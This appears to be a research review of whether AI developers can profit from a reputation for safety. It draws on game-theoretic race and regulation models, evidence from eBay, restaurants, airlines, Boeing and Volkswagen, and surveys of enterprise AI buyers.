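In a race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth far more than the market income. A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe developer and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival, 1.5 times as fast. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind of rival, safe work pays better only when p, the probability that an unsafe developer loses its gains, is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78 percent. But developers would earn more if they all worked safely than if they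 all worked unsafely whenever p is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 percent. When p is between 33 and 78 percent, developers who copy their most successful competitors all end up working unsafely and earn less than if they had all worked safely. With five developers in the race, the upper limit rises from 78 to 94 percent, because it is more likely that at least one of them will cut corners and win.

This game includes a simple form of reputation. In each round, buyers may find out that a developer is working unsafely and refuse to use its product, which gives a safe rival the whole market for that round. In a short race this changes almost nothing, because the prize is worth 100 per round and buyers can withhold at most 4. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher version, in which a developer caught working unsafely loses its sales for many later rounds, and found the same results for a short race.

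In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and buyers have real influence over which developers do better. If buyers never notice unsafe work, the model's formula implies that developers that are always safe do better than unsafe ones only once the risk of disaster reaches 64 percent. If buyers notice it in half of all rounds, safe developers do better even with no risk of disaster. If buyers also stay away for many rounds afterwards, the effect is the same as if they noticed every time. The short race thus resembles Klein and Leffler's final period of business, in which reputation does not restrain a seller.

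Han and colleagues measured social welfare by the developers' average earnings. They concluded that unsafe development is best for society when the risk in a short race is below 33 percent, but this is misleading for disasters that harm outsiders, whose losses aren't counted. They also studied a version in which a disaster costs the other developer part or all of its earnings, but it too leaves out harm to people outside the race.

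In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models and people played a version of this race with the same earnings per round. In this version, only the winner risks disaster. A developer that cuts corners and loses keeps its market income, so it has even less reason to be careful.

Safe developers might try to discipline unsafe ones themselves. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which they can slow an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting its misconduct to the media, but also slow themselves by doing so. If both lose the same amount of speed and the punishment is strong enough to halt them, safe development spreads wherever it is in the developers' common interest. Few companies would stop their own progress to achieve that. Copying the rival's last move, which often sustains cooperation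 in other games, did not make this race safer.

Faster safety research may not end the race either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is above the threshold. Even when the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can advance, racing at full speed remains a possible equilibrium.

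### Users who watch the regulator

Another group of games leaves out the race and adds users who decide whether to adopt AI at all. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators. A safe product is worth 4 to the user who adopts it, and an unsafe one is worth less or does harm. Adoption brings the developer 4 in sales and the regulator 4 in funding. Safe development costs 0.5, and a regulator that enforces the rules fines an unsafe developer 1.5.

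In the basic version of the model, users can't tell good regulators from bad ones. Enforcement costs a regulator money and brings it nothing, so regulators stop enforcing and developers stop building safe AI. Larger fines don't change this, because regulators don't impose them. Users then adopt unsafe AI if it is still somewhat useful to them, and otherwise adopt none.

The outcome changes when users know each regulator's record and adopt AI only under one that enforces. A lax regulator then loses its funding, worth 4. If enforcement costs 0.5, regulators enforce, developers comply and users adopt. If it costs 5, more than the funding, this outcome no longer holds. Developers do better by being safe if the share of users who adopt, multiplied by the share of regulators who enforce, is above one third.

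A developer can't build its own reputation in this game. If it works safely under a lax regulator, cautious users still reject its product, and it loses the 0.5 it spent on safety. Users also can't choose between developers. The game therefore supports the case for credible regulators but provides little evidence on whether a company like Anthropic can profit from being safer than its rivals.

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the three roles of user, developer and regulator. When the game lasted one round, letting users act on the regulator's record made agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o more trusting and more compliant, but agents based on Mistral Large mostly stopped trusting and complying. Over ten rounds, the GPT-4o agents playing developers and regulators began cooperatively and became less so, while those playing users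 trusted little throughout. Such different results from two models, both now old, are weak evidence of how companies and customers behave. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledged that the game leaves out competition between developers, and that compliance could become a selling point that offsets much of its cost. They mentioned Anthropic as a company in the part of the market where this could happen.

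### Users who check the developer

In Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), *Trust or Check?*, users can inspect the developer's conduct themselves, at a cost. Trust here means checking less often. A user and a developer meet for ten rounds, and users follow one of five strategies:

- always adopt, without checking
- never adopt
- adopt at first, check every round, and stop if the developer is unsafe
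- do the same, but after three safe rounds check only a quarter of the time
- do the same as the constant checker, but after three unsafe rounds check only a quarter of the time

A user gains 4 per round from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. The developer gains 4 per round from a user who adopts and loses 0.5 by working safely. The penalty for unsafe work is as low as 0.1 in some runs.

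With that low penalty, a safe developer earns 3.5 per round from any user who adopts. An unsafe one earns 3.9 from a user who never checks, but only 0.39 from one who checks, because that user leaves after the first round. Safe developers therefore earn more than unsafe ones as long as more than about 11 percent of adopting users check, so a small group of users who check can protect those who don't.

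Checking whether developers are safe takes effort, and users who don't check benefit from it too. When nearly all developers are safe, users who never check do best, and others copy them. Once too few users check, unsafe development spreads. Bashir and colleagues found that a market where all products are safe and everyone adopts them without checking is stable only if the penalty for unsafe development exceeds the cost of safety, so trust alone can't sustain it.

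Safety depended heavily on the cost of checking. With the penalty at 0.1, developers converged on safety when checking cost very little. At a cost of 0.5 per check, safe and unsafe periods alternated, and at a cost of 1, users eventually abandoned the technology and developers stayed unsafe. Users who relax after three good rounds spend less than half as much on checking as those who never relax, so some trust makes it easier to stay watchful. In separate simulations, where players learned by trial and error instead of copying one another, developers stayed safe at higher costs. Safety still broke down at a cost of 2 in the standard setting, but when players experimented more, 56 percent of developers remained safe.

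These results fit service reliability much better than catastrophic safety, which few customers could check however much they spent. The game also assumes that a check always reveals the truth and that each developer is always safe or always unsafe. So no developer in the game can behave well for three rounds and then exploit the trust it has won, although a price premium is supposed to overcome the temptation to do exactly that.

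### Users who rely on the media

Most customers learn about a developer's conduct from others. In May 2024, a new Google search feature suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, and Google improved the feature after the story spread. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to introduce the game closest to a market for developers' reputations. Users can pay for careful reporting that identifies a developer's conduct correctly 90 percent of the time, or follow free reporting that is no better than chance. They can also adopt or refuse AI without reading anything. A developer earns a payoff of 0.4 from each adoption.

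Among users who read careful reports, a safe developer sells to 90 percent and an unsafe one to 10 percent, a difference worth 0.32 per reader. If safety costs 0.1 per user, it is profitable when more than 31 percent of users read such reports. If the reports were right only 60 percent of the time, the difference would be worth 0.08 per reader, and safety would not be profitable even if everyone read them.

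As with checking, careful reporting makes developers safer, so users stop paying for it. Unsafe developers then return until users start paying for it again. The outcome also depends on the starting point. In one setting, the market kept cycling if 50 percent of developers were safe at first, but ended with only unsafe developers and no users if 45 percent were. In another setting, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points, and 38.6 percent led to that collapse. Simulated markets of 100 users and 50 developers, in which players sometimes tried new strategies at random, did recover from the collapse.

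The media's effect also depends on whom reporters investigate. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds regulators to a similar game. If reporters give factual accounts of developers, users can come to trust AI without formal regulation. If they report on regulators instead, the results are much like those without any media.

Both findings depend on reporters being able to tell safe developers from unsafe ones. They often can when a product gives absurd advice or leaks conversations. Reports on how well developers guard against catastrophes could be little more accurate than a coin toss. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also limited their game to harm to the user, who has a personal reason to pay for good information.

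### Business customers who pay for accidents

Many users never deal with the developer directly. They might use a chatbot from a travel agency that has bought access to a model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing businesses like this agency. If the chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers or the agency pays the fine. The provider suffers no direct loss, but it can charge more for a model that causes fewer accidents.

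In this model, competition makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because each gains customers when its own costs fall. The provider may invest too little, because its safety work benefits every agency but it bargains with each separately and receives only part of the gain. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for more safety than these separate deals produce. The provider has more incentive to invest when there are more customers, and with enough of them it may do all the safety work itself.

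A developer could plausibly earn money from safety this way without being well known to the public, because the buyer pays for accidents and can save money by choosing a safer model. Tsoy's analysis covers only ordinary errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic risks. It also assumes a single provider, which leaves open whether competing developers could charge extra for safety or would have to provide it at no extra charge to keep their customers.

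## What happened to safe and unsafe firms in other industries

AI developers have sold to businesses for only a few years, which is too short to show what a reputation for safety is worth in the long run. Economists have studied older markets for decades, measuring how much more buyers pay a trusted seller, how much business a firm loses after a failure, and whether its careful rivals gain or suffer. They know most about small failures that buyers notice quickly, such as a postcard that doesn't match its description, and much less about disasters.

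### What buyers pay for a good record

On the auction site eBay, buyers usually pay before the seller sends the goods, so they need a reason to trust the seller. After each sale, buyers can leave a good, neutral or bad rating, and eBay displays the seller's score, the number of people who left good ratings minus the number who left bad ones. Sellers with high scores often get better prices, but this may be partly because they have better goods or write better descriptions.

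*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment designed to separate these explanations. One of the researchers, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a feedback score above 2,000. He opened seven new accounts without ratings and sorted postcards into 200 pairs of similar lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his established name and the other under a new one. In the 198 usable pairs, the established name sold 63 percent of its lots and the new ones sold 56 percent. The researchers estimated that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1 percent more, or $1.23 on a lot of median price.

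The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to about 19 percent. Some of the premium may also come from Swanson's past customers, who made up 24 percent of the bidding on the established account's lots and 11 percent on the others. Whether the premium comes from past customers hardly matters for an AI developer, because customers who return after a good experience are also part of the trust feedback.

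A similar premium for a careful AI developer would be 8 per unit in the earlier example, where careful production costs 100. That premium keeps the developer careful if buyers have at least a 12.5 percent chance each year of discovering carelessness. Carelessness that causes outages easily meets that condition, but weak protection against a disaster that happens once in 50 years does not, because the disaster has only about a 2 percent chance of exposing it each year.

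It's less clear that the premium keeps growing as a seller's record gets longer. The new accounts collected up to 17 good ratings during the experiment, with no measurable benefit. Resnick and colleagues also reviewed 15 earlier studies, most of which found that good ratings help. In one, on golf clubs, sellers with more than 675 good ratings earned over 10 percent more than new sellers, but the gain from each additional rating fell sharply. If AI customers behave the same way, a good reputation would bring a developer a lasting gain that eventually stops growing.

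Building a customer base can also take a long time. *The Slow Growth of New Plants* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2016) studied American factories that make nearly identical goods, such as ready-mixed concrete. New plants were no less efficient than established ones, but they were much smaller and closed the gap slowly. They had less demand, and they built it up mainly by producing and selling more rather than by getting older. This looks like the trust feedback, but buyers may just have needed time to find out that a plant existed. If trust in AI developers grows that slowly, it may come too late, as in the earlier model of two developers.

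### What a bad rating costs

A good record can lose much of its value quickly. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010), which followed eBay sellers over time, found that sales grew by 5 percent a week before a seller's first negative rating and shrank by 8 percent a week afterwards. At those rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would have 163 a week after ten weeks of growth, or 43 after ten weeks of decline. Later negative ratings had much less effect.

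This was not an experiment, so the rating may not have caused the whole decline. A seller who becomes careless or loses interest may get a bad rating and lose sales for the same reason. Cabral and Hortacsu also found that later negative ratings arrived 25 percent faster than the first, a smaller change than the doubling Fishman and Rob cited from an earlier version of Cabral and Hortacsu's work. Sellers with poor reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and they collected more negative ratings than usual just before they left. Klein and Leffler's theory predicts this for a firm with no future sales to lose, but these sellers may also have stopped trying because their businesses were failing.

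Buyers can punish a seller for a bad record only if they notice it. In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues gave some of their new accounts one or two negative ratings and offered 35 more pairs of lots. Accounts without negative ratings sold 16 lots and accounts with them sold 14, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet a bad rating was useful information, because in earlier eBay data buyers reported problems in 2.5 percent of sales by new sellers who already had one bad or neutral rating, compared with 0.7 percent of sales by those who had none.

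Resnick and colleagues suspected that most buyers never saw the negative ratings, because they had to click on the seller's score to find them. A sample of 35 pairs could also have missed a small effect. But an early version of Cabral and Hortacsu's study supports the first explanation. It found that the share of negative ratings affected prices only after 2003, when eBay began to display it next to the score. Reading Anthropic's 153-page system card takes much more effort than clicking on a score, so publishing safety results may do little for a developer's sales unless someone condenses them into a form that buyers will see.

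### When everyone can see the grade

Diners can't inspect a restaurant's kitchen, and food poisoning is hard to trace to a particular meal. Los Angeles County inspectors were already scoring every restaurant's hygiene when, in 1998, the county began requiring restaurants to post a letter grade in the window. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores then rose, customers became more responsive to differences in hygiene, and hospitalizations for foodborne illness fell by about 20 percent.

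Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data, added cases of illnesses that doctors must report, and found that the last result, the fall in illness, "does not hold up". One complication was that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state. When cases fall back to normal after such an outbreak, the fall can look like the effect of a new policy.

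The higher scores are still evidence that restaurants respond when customers can see a grade. But a restaurant can improve its score by fixing whatever inspectors check, even if this prevents few illnesses, and inspectors may become more lenient when a lower grade would drive customers away. An AI developer could likewise get better at a published safety test without becoming much less likely to cause harm.

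Reputation had some effect on restaurants even without the grade cards. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that restaurants had more reason to be clean if they belonged to a chain or were in areas where customers tended to return. Franchised branches, though, tended to rely on the chain's good name and do less to stay clean themselves. Only about a quarter of the county's restaurants would have earned an A before 1998. Hygiene improved significantly once the cards appeared, and Jin and Leslie concluded that reputation may be a poor substitute for full information.

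### What a crash costs an airline

Airline safety resembles the prevention of AI catastrophes in that failures are rare and severe, and customers learn almost nothing about safety from an ordinary purchase. In theory, airlines should differ in how safe they are, because equally safe airlines compete on price until neither makes much profit. If one becomes much safer, it can charge cautious passengers more while its rival sells cheap tickets to everyone else, and both earn more.

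A reputation for safety rarely gives firms a growing advantage. Savage reports in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that most major American airlines have statistically indistinguishable safety records and seldom mention safety in their advertising. Passengers can compare fares and legroom, but a single airline has so few crashes that its record is a poor guide to the safety of its next flight. After a crash, passengers may not know whether to blame the airline or the weather. Data on pilot training and maintenance are hard to get, and even experts can't say precisely how much a given amount of training improves safety. An airline that advertised its low crash rate might also scare people away from flying altogether.

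Airlines lose some customers after a crash. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) compared demand after accidents with the demand expected without them. It found little or no response before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and only weak signs of one afterwards. Savage, citing the study's data for 1960 to 1985, puts the loss at 10 to 15 percent of one month's demand. Taiwanese airlines lost more between 1981 and 1999, about 22 percent of their passengers for two and a half months after a crash. Both figures may be too low, because an airline can cut its fares after a crash to keep its planes full.

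A loss of 10 to 15 percent of one month's demand is about 1 percent of a year's. Suppose neglecting maintenance raises an airline's chance of a crash by five percentage points a year. The expected loss of revenue from departing customers is then 0.05 percent a year, or about 0.23 percent by the Taiwanese figures. If lost customers were the only penalty, an airline would have little reason to spend much on preventing crashes.

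Investors apparently didn't expect large losses either. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, report Borenstein and Zimmerman's finding that an airline's shares lost an average of $4.5 million in value after an accident, compared with about $40 million in lost ticket sales for an average airline. Lost sales are not the same as lost profit, and insurance covers most of the direct costs. But Borenstein and Zimmerman judged the fall in share value to be very small compared with a crash's total cost to society.

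Flying is extremely safe. Regulators set minimum standards, and public fear of flying may help too. In one comparison of 30 common risks that Savage cites, people dreaded commercial aviation the most. This fear gives the whole industry a reason to be safe, but no single airline much reason to be safer than its rivals. Regulation may also weaken the reward for extra care, since passengers who expect every licensed airline to be safe have little reason to compare their safety.

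A bad reputation for safety seems to hurt the worst airlines more than merely careless ones. Savage notes that some airlines with notoriously bad records had to shrink or close. A careless airline can go years without a visible rise in crashes, and airlines near bankruptcy are the most tempted to save on maintenance. If AI buyers behave like passengers, they will abandon a developer with a terrible record but won't pay much extra for one that is safer than average.

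### Boeing and its customers

Boeing sells to airlines, which are professional buyers like an AI developer's customers. Two of its new 737 MAX jets crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing* (Divakaruni and Navarro, 2025) attributes the crashes to a design flaw. New engines made the aircraft less stable, and Boeing compensated with software that relied on a single sensor and could act without the pilot. Boeing, which wanted to minimize pilot training, left the software out of the pilots' handbook. By the end of 2017, airlines had placed 4,387 orders for a jet whose danger they couldn't see.

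Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. One estimate that Divakaruni and Navarro cite puts Boeing's fines, compensation and legal fees at $21 billion, and its losses from 1,200 canceled orders at up to $60 billion. Both are far more than airlines lose after a crash. But customers would have canceled some orders even if they had still trusted Boeing, because they couldn't fly the plane in the United States for 20 months and the pandemic left many airlines with more aircraft than they needed.

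Some of Boeing's customers had no ready alternative when the 737 MAX was grounded. Southwest flew only 737s and operated two-thirds of all MAX flights in the United States. When the grounding left it short of planes, its fares on the affected routes rose by 1.7 percent, or about $4, which was five times the increase in its operating costs. American and United owned other types of aircraft, and their fares rose only in line with costs. A business that already uses several AI developers (economists call this multi-homing) could leave a careless one more easily than Southwest could leave Boeing.

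In an Atmosphere Research survey covered in Travel Market Report's *Many Consumers Don't Want to Fly the 737 MAX When It Returns*, only 14 percent of passengers said they would definitely fly on the MAX within six months of its return. More than two in five said they would accept a less convenient or more expensive flight to avoid it, although Atmosphere did not expect that many to do so. Such resistance can fade. INFORMS (2020), a professional society for operations research, noted that after a DC-10 crashed in Iowa in 1989, passengers' resistance to that aircraft had practically disappeared by the end of the year. If people avoid the MAX, its seats also get cheaper and attract other passengers.

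In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. AVweb's *Booking Tool Allows Passengers To Opt Out Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* reports that searches excluding the plane then rose 15-fold on the travel site Kayak. Without the number of such searches before the accident, we can't tell how many people excluded the plane afterwards, and the searches don't show which flights they booked.

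Boeing's orders have since recovered. AIAA's *Boeing Delivers 600 Jets in 2025, Marking Strongest Year Since 2018* (2026) cites a Reuters count of 1,075 net orders for Boeing in 2025 and 889 for Airbus. Kamel's *Boeing beat Airbus for jet orders and hit seven-year delivery high* (2026) gives a higher figure of 1,173 for Boeing. It was the first year since 2018 that Boeing had won more orders than Airbus. Catchpole's *Boeing jet deliveries drop 14% in October* (2026) reports that October 2026 was Boeing's best October for net orders since 1997. Most of those orders came from a single leasing company, which ordered 140 MAX jets.

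These orders show that a manufacturer can recover commercially from two fatal crashes and a grounding when its customers have few alternatives. Airlines have only two large suppliers, and each can build a limited number of planes. Euronews' *The Trump bump* (2026) also credits politics in its headline. For both reasons, the orders are a poor measure of restored trust. Boeing still delivered fewer aircraft than Airbus in the first ten months of 2026, 524 against 621.

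### When careful firms suffer too

Customers sometimes blame a whole industry for one firm's failure. In Taiwan, after one airline had a crash, traffic on other airlines fell by about 5 percent for a while, according to research that Savage cites. Some passengers switched airlines, but more seem to have stopped flying.

The effect was larger for toys. In 2007 American companies recalled large numbers of children's products, mostly because they contained too much lead. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2012) examines toy sales that Christmas. Manufacturers that had recalled nothing sold about a quarter fewer toys for infants and preschool children than in earlier years. Yet when a company recalled one type of toy, sales of its other types did not fall disproportionately. Parents seem to have judged toys by type more than by manufacturer.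 Customers might react to an AI disaster in the same way, for example by becoming wary of all autonomous agents, whoever made them.

Volkswagen's fraud is especially relevant because the direct harm fell mainly on people who weren't its customers. In 2015 American regulators revealed that the company's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, the cars polluted far more than the law allowed. Bachmann and colleagues estimated in *Firms and Collective Reputation* that the scandal cost BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart billions of dollars in American sales. Some Volkswagen customers switched to these brands, but the damage to German cars' reputation outweighed that gain.

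The case shows that buyers can react strongly to a hidden fault once a credible outsider exposes it. It does not prove that they care much about pollution that harms other people, because they may have disliked being lied to or worried about repairs and resale value. A similar reaction could hurt a careful AI developer, because customers may punish it for a competitor's fraud.

A scandal at one company does not always hurt others. Morning Consult (2024), a polling company, found that the American public's net trust in airlines rose by three points to 18 in the year to February 2024, despite Boeing's troubles. It noted that a scandal at one airline often hurts the others, but in this case the public apparently blamed the manufacturer and not the airlines. A business that builds a product on someone else's AI model might escape blame in the same way, which would give it less reason to choose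 a careful developer.

### How close these markets are to AI

The table compares the cases with two of the things that a business might trust an AI developer to provide.

| Product | Do buyers notice failures? | How often do they buy? | Does a regulator check first? | Who suffers most? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcards on eBay | Usually, on delivery | Often | No | The buyer |
| Restaurant meals | Rarely without a grade | Often | Inspectors visit | The diner |
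| Airline flights | Only after an accident | Varies widely | Yes | Passengers |
| Boeing aircraft | Mostly after an accident | Every few years | Yes | Passengers and crew |
| Toys in 2007 | Rarely, if the fault is lead | Often | Mostly after sale | The buyer's child |
| Volkswagen diesels | Not without special tests | Every few years | Yes, but the tests failed | Outsiders |
| AI: service reliability | Within weeks | Continually | Seldom | The buyer and its customers |
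| AI: catastrophic safety | Almost never in advance | Continually | Seldom | Mostly outsiders |

Service reliability is most like the eBay market, because buyers suffer from the failures themselves and soon notice them. The premium could be larger than 8 percent, because businesses know far more about their supplier than a postcard collector does, and a failed insurance letter costs more than a disappointing postcard. But a large business can test a new developer's model on its own documents before signing a contract. Swanson's customers couldn't examine the postcards before buying, so they had to rely more on the seller's record.

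Boeing, like many AI developers, sells to professional customers, but its customers cannot switch suppliers as easily. An airline waits years for new aircraft and has to train its pilots to fly them, while a business can often switch to a different AI model within weeks. A developer that lost its customers' trust could therefore lose sales much faster than Boeing did, though it could also win them back sooner with a better model.

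Airlines and Volkswagen are the better comparisons for catastrophic safety. Even passengers, whose own lives are at stake, reward airlines only weakly for extra safety, so an insurer that buys an AI model would probably reward its developer less.

Airlines and aircraft need official approval, so passengers can leave safety to the regulator. Buyers of AI models seldom have that assurance and may pay more attention to a developer's own record, which could help a careful developer. But aviation regulators also investigate crashes and can ground an unsafe plane, which is how Boeing's customers found out what was wrong with the MAX. Where no one has comparable powers over AI models, buyers who rely on a developer's reputation have less evidence that it is deserved.

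## What buyers say about safety in surveys and choice experiments

In surveys, companies that buy AI models usually rank safety, or at least security, near the top of their reasons for choosing a supplier, often above price. But respondents give up nothing by calling safety important, and few experiments have made people choose between safety and a lower price or better capability. If buyers do mean what they say, a careful AI developer should earn a premium more easily than a careful airline does.

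### What business buyers say decides their choice

Early evidence that buyers value safety came from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. In November 2024 it listed the reasons organizations most often gave for moving to a new language model. Forty-six percent named security and safety, 44 percent price, 42 percent performance and 41 percent expanded capabilities (quoted in Willison 2024). These add up to 173 percent, so respondents could evidently pick several reasons, and security and safety led price by only two points. The survey also combined security and safety in one answer, so a bank could have chosen it out of concern about either leaked records or dangerous models. Menlo Ventures added that some companies had switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the state of the art, which suggests that performance mattered most to them (quoted in Willison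 2024).

Eight months later, Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at companies with at least 5,000 employees and at startups that had raised at least $5 million. It concluded that they chose models for performance and moved to the best new model even when older ones became ten times cheaper. It gave no figure for safety. Only 11 percent of respondents, or about 17 people, had changed suppliers in the past year, too few to show much about why companies switch. Large companies were also reluctant to use Chinese developers' services. This suggests that a developer's identity can count against it, though the reluctance may have more to do with data security and politics than with how carefully the developer tests its models.

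The two surveys don't show that buyers lost interest in safety, because the 2025 respondents were building AI applications and probably cared most about whether a model could do the job. Both results are also convenient for an investor in Anthropic, which was known for safety and, by 2025, had the most popular models for writing code.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, has run similar surveys. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 chief information officers in 15 industries. Security and cost had become more important to them relative to accuracy and reliability. One buyer said that all the models now did most tasks well enough, so price mattered more. For highly visible applications, companies tended to prefer leading models with well-known names, and many had bought ChatGPT because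 their employees already knew and loved it. This kind of reputation is valuable, but a developer can get it through fame alone, without being careful.

The firm's next survey, reported in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), covered 100 executives at large companies. Sixty-five percent preferred to buy from established suppliers when they could, citing trust, easier purchasing and integration with their existing systems. About 80 percent were comfortable getting models directly from the developer, up from about 40 percent in March 2024. Trust in both OpenAI and Anthropic had risen, which helps them but gives neither an obvious advantage over the other. The respondents came from a research vendor's database and were not a random sample.

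The largest of these surveys, Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), has no AI investor behind it. In July 2026, the polling company asked 3,003 American managers how important each of 12 factors was in deciding whether to keep or change AI platforms. Among the 500 managers at companies with at least 5,000 employees, 78 percent called accuracy and quality "very important", compared with 75 percent for security, privacy and data handling, 73 percent for legal and compliance requirements, and 52 percent for total cost. The margin of error is four points, so the first three are almost tied.

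Managers at large companies that had recently changed their AI tools gave similar reasons: 49 percent cited better quality, 48 percent cited security, privacy or data governance, and 22 percent cited lower cost. These answers are better evidence than the general ratings because they concern decisions the companies had already made. However, managers may prefer to remember acting for responsible reasons rather than to save money.

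### Why a high rating may be worth little

A factor can be very important to buyers without deciding which supplier they choose. If two developers both pass the insurer's security review, the insurer will pick the one whose model writes better letters.

Morning Consult's *Enterprise AI for SMBs*, a study of small and midsize businesses, offers some support for this explanation. Trustworthiness was among the most common reasons for considering AI products. But when asked what had stopped them from adopting a particular tool, only 8.5 percent of buyers said the supplier couldn't pass a security review, while 27.5 percent cited a large upfront commitment and 27.3 percent cited complicated pricing. The security figure may be low because most suppliers are good enough to pass. Buyers may also never review the suppliers they distrust, in which case the figure understates how much trust matters.

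In Morning Consult's survey of large companies, "security" appears alongside privacy and data handling, so a manager who ticks it is probably thinking of the company's own records. None of the leading answers in these surveys mentions harm to outsiders. The surveys are useful evidence about demand for data security and service reliability, but provide almost none about demand for protection against catastrophic harm.

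Survey respondents may not be the people who pay. PYMNTS's *The AI Model Most Favored by Enterprises Is Not What You Think* contrasts Menlo Ventures' technical respondents with chief financial officers surveyed in 2024, 46.7 percent of whom named high costs as a drawback of generative AI. An engineer can prefer a safer, more expensive model but have to use the one the finance department approves.

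### How buyers see Anthropic and its rivals

Buyers can reward careful developers only if they know which developers are careful. Morning Consult's study of smaller businesses examined which AI brands buyers associated with 18 needs. Anthropic had about 2 percent of the associations, the smallest share of the eight brands compared, while Google had 16 percent among business managers. More than 40 percent of buyers didn't associate Anthropic with any of the needs.

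Morning Consult then calculated whether buyers linked each brand with a particular need more or less often than the brand's overall prominence would predict. The table combines the scores for business managers from *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Advantage* and *OpenAI in the SMB Market*, both by Pink, and from Morning Consult's *Google's Enterprise AI Advantage*.

| What buyers want | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
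|---|---|---|---|
| Governance that would pass an audit | +6 | −4 | −5 |
| Reliability for business use | +3 | −1 | −5 |
| Trustworthy AI | −1 | +3 | +6 |
| Measurable value | −7 | −4 | 0 |

Anthropic scores best on governance and reliability, so some AI buyers seem to know about its record. But the scores are relative to what we would expect from each brand's size. Suppose that, based on size alone, we would expect 60 percent of managers to associate Google with good governance and 20 percent to associate Anthropic with it. With the scores above, the actual figures would be 55 and 26 percent, and Google would still be far ahead.

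Anthropic also has no advantage on "trustworthy AI", which 45 percent of business managers named as a reason to consider buying. Google has that advantage, even though managers rate it poorly on governance. Morning Consult suggests that people trust Google because they use it, and 73.5 percent of respondents had used one of its AI tools in the past four weeks. If familiarity creates trust, a developer with a billion users can become widely trusted even if it is careless.

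The summaries don't include the number of participants. Morning Consult sells research to companies that want to improve their brands, so it has a reason to find weaknesses. The study also leaves out the largest customers.

Publicizing safety work may not help much. In May 2026, *Collaboration, credibility and AI security*, by the market research company Vanson Bourne, surveyed 100 British managers who help choose their organizations' technology. It used Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a joint effort with cybersecurity companies, as an example of suppliers working together on new risks. Seventy-five percent of respondents said such cooperation increased their trust, but 55 percent said only slightly. Just 7 percent saw suppliers' announcements about AI security and safety work simply as a genuine effort, while 65 percent thought they were at least as much about promotion. Respondents wanted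 independent checks and measurable results.

Consumers who have used Claude think well of it. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Of the 592 who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59 percent put Claude higher. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76 percent of its users, compared with 41 percent of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. For ChatGPT, 54 percent of non-users ranked it in their top three, 24 points lower than the share of users who did.

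We would expect this pattern if using a product builds trust in it, as the trust feedback requires. It could also arise because people who already trusted Claude were more likely to try it, and Zou couldn't separate the two explanations. Either way, Anthropic's reputation doesn't seem to stand out among people who haven't tried Claude. Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI’s Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation* found something similar among 302 American adults in May 2026. People who pay for premium subscriptions were adopting Claude, but its reputation score was below average, and only 23.9 percent of respondents felt strongly that it matched their values.

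### What people would give up for safety

In a choice experiment, researchers show people several products that differ in price and other features and ask which they would choose. Because no option is best in every way, researchers can infer from the answers how much of one feature people would give up for another. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how purchasing managers trade an AI developer's safety against price and capability. The closest studies involve consumers, and most of them concern privacy.

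Zou's survey included a choice experiment in which each person chose six times between two imaginary AI subscriptions, with the option of taking neither. The plans varied in monthly price and in whether employees could read conversations, whether the developer trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Raising the price by $1 made people about one percentage point less likely to choose a plan. Preventing employees from reading conversations made them 11.6 points more likely to choose it, so that feature was worth $11.20 a month. Avoiding sponsored content was worth $6.46, and keeping conversations out of training was worth only $2.97.

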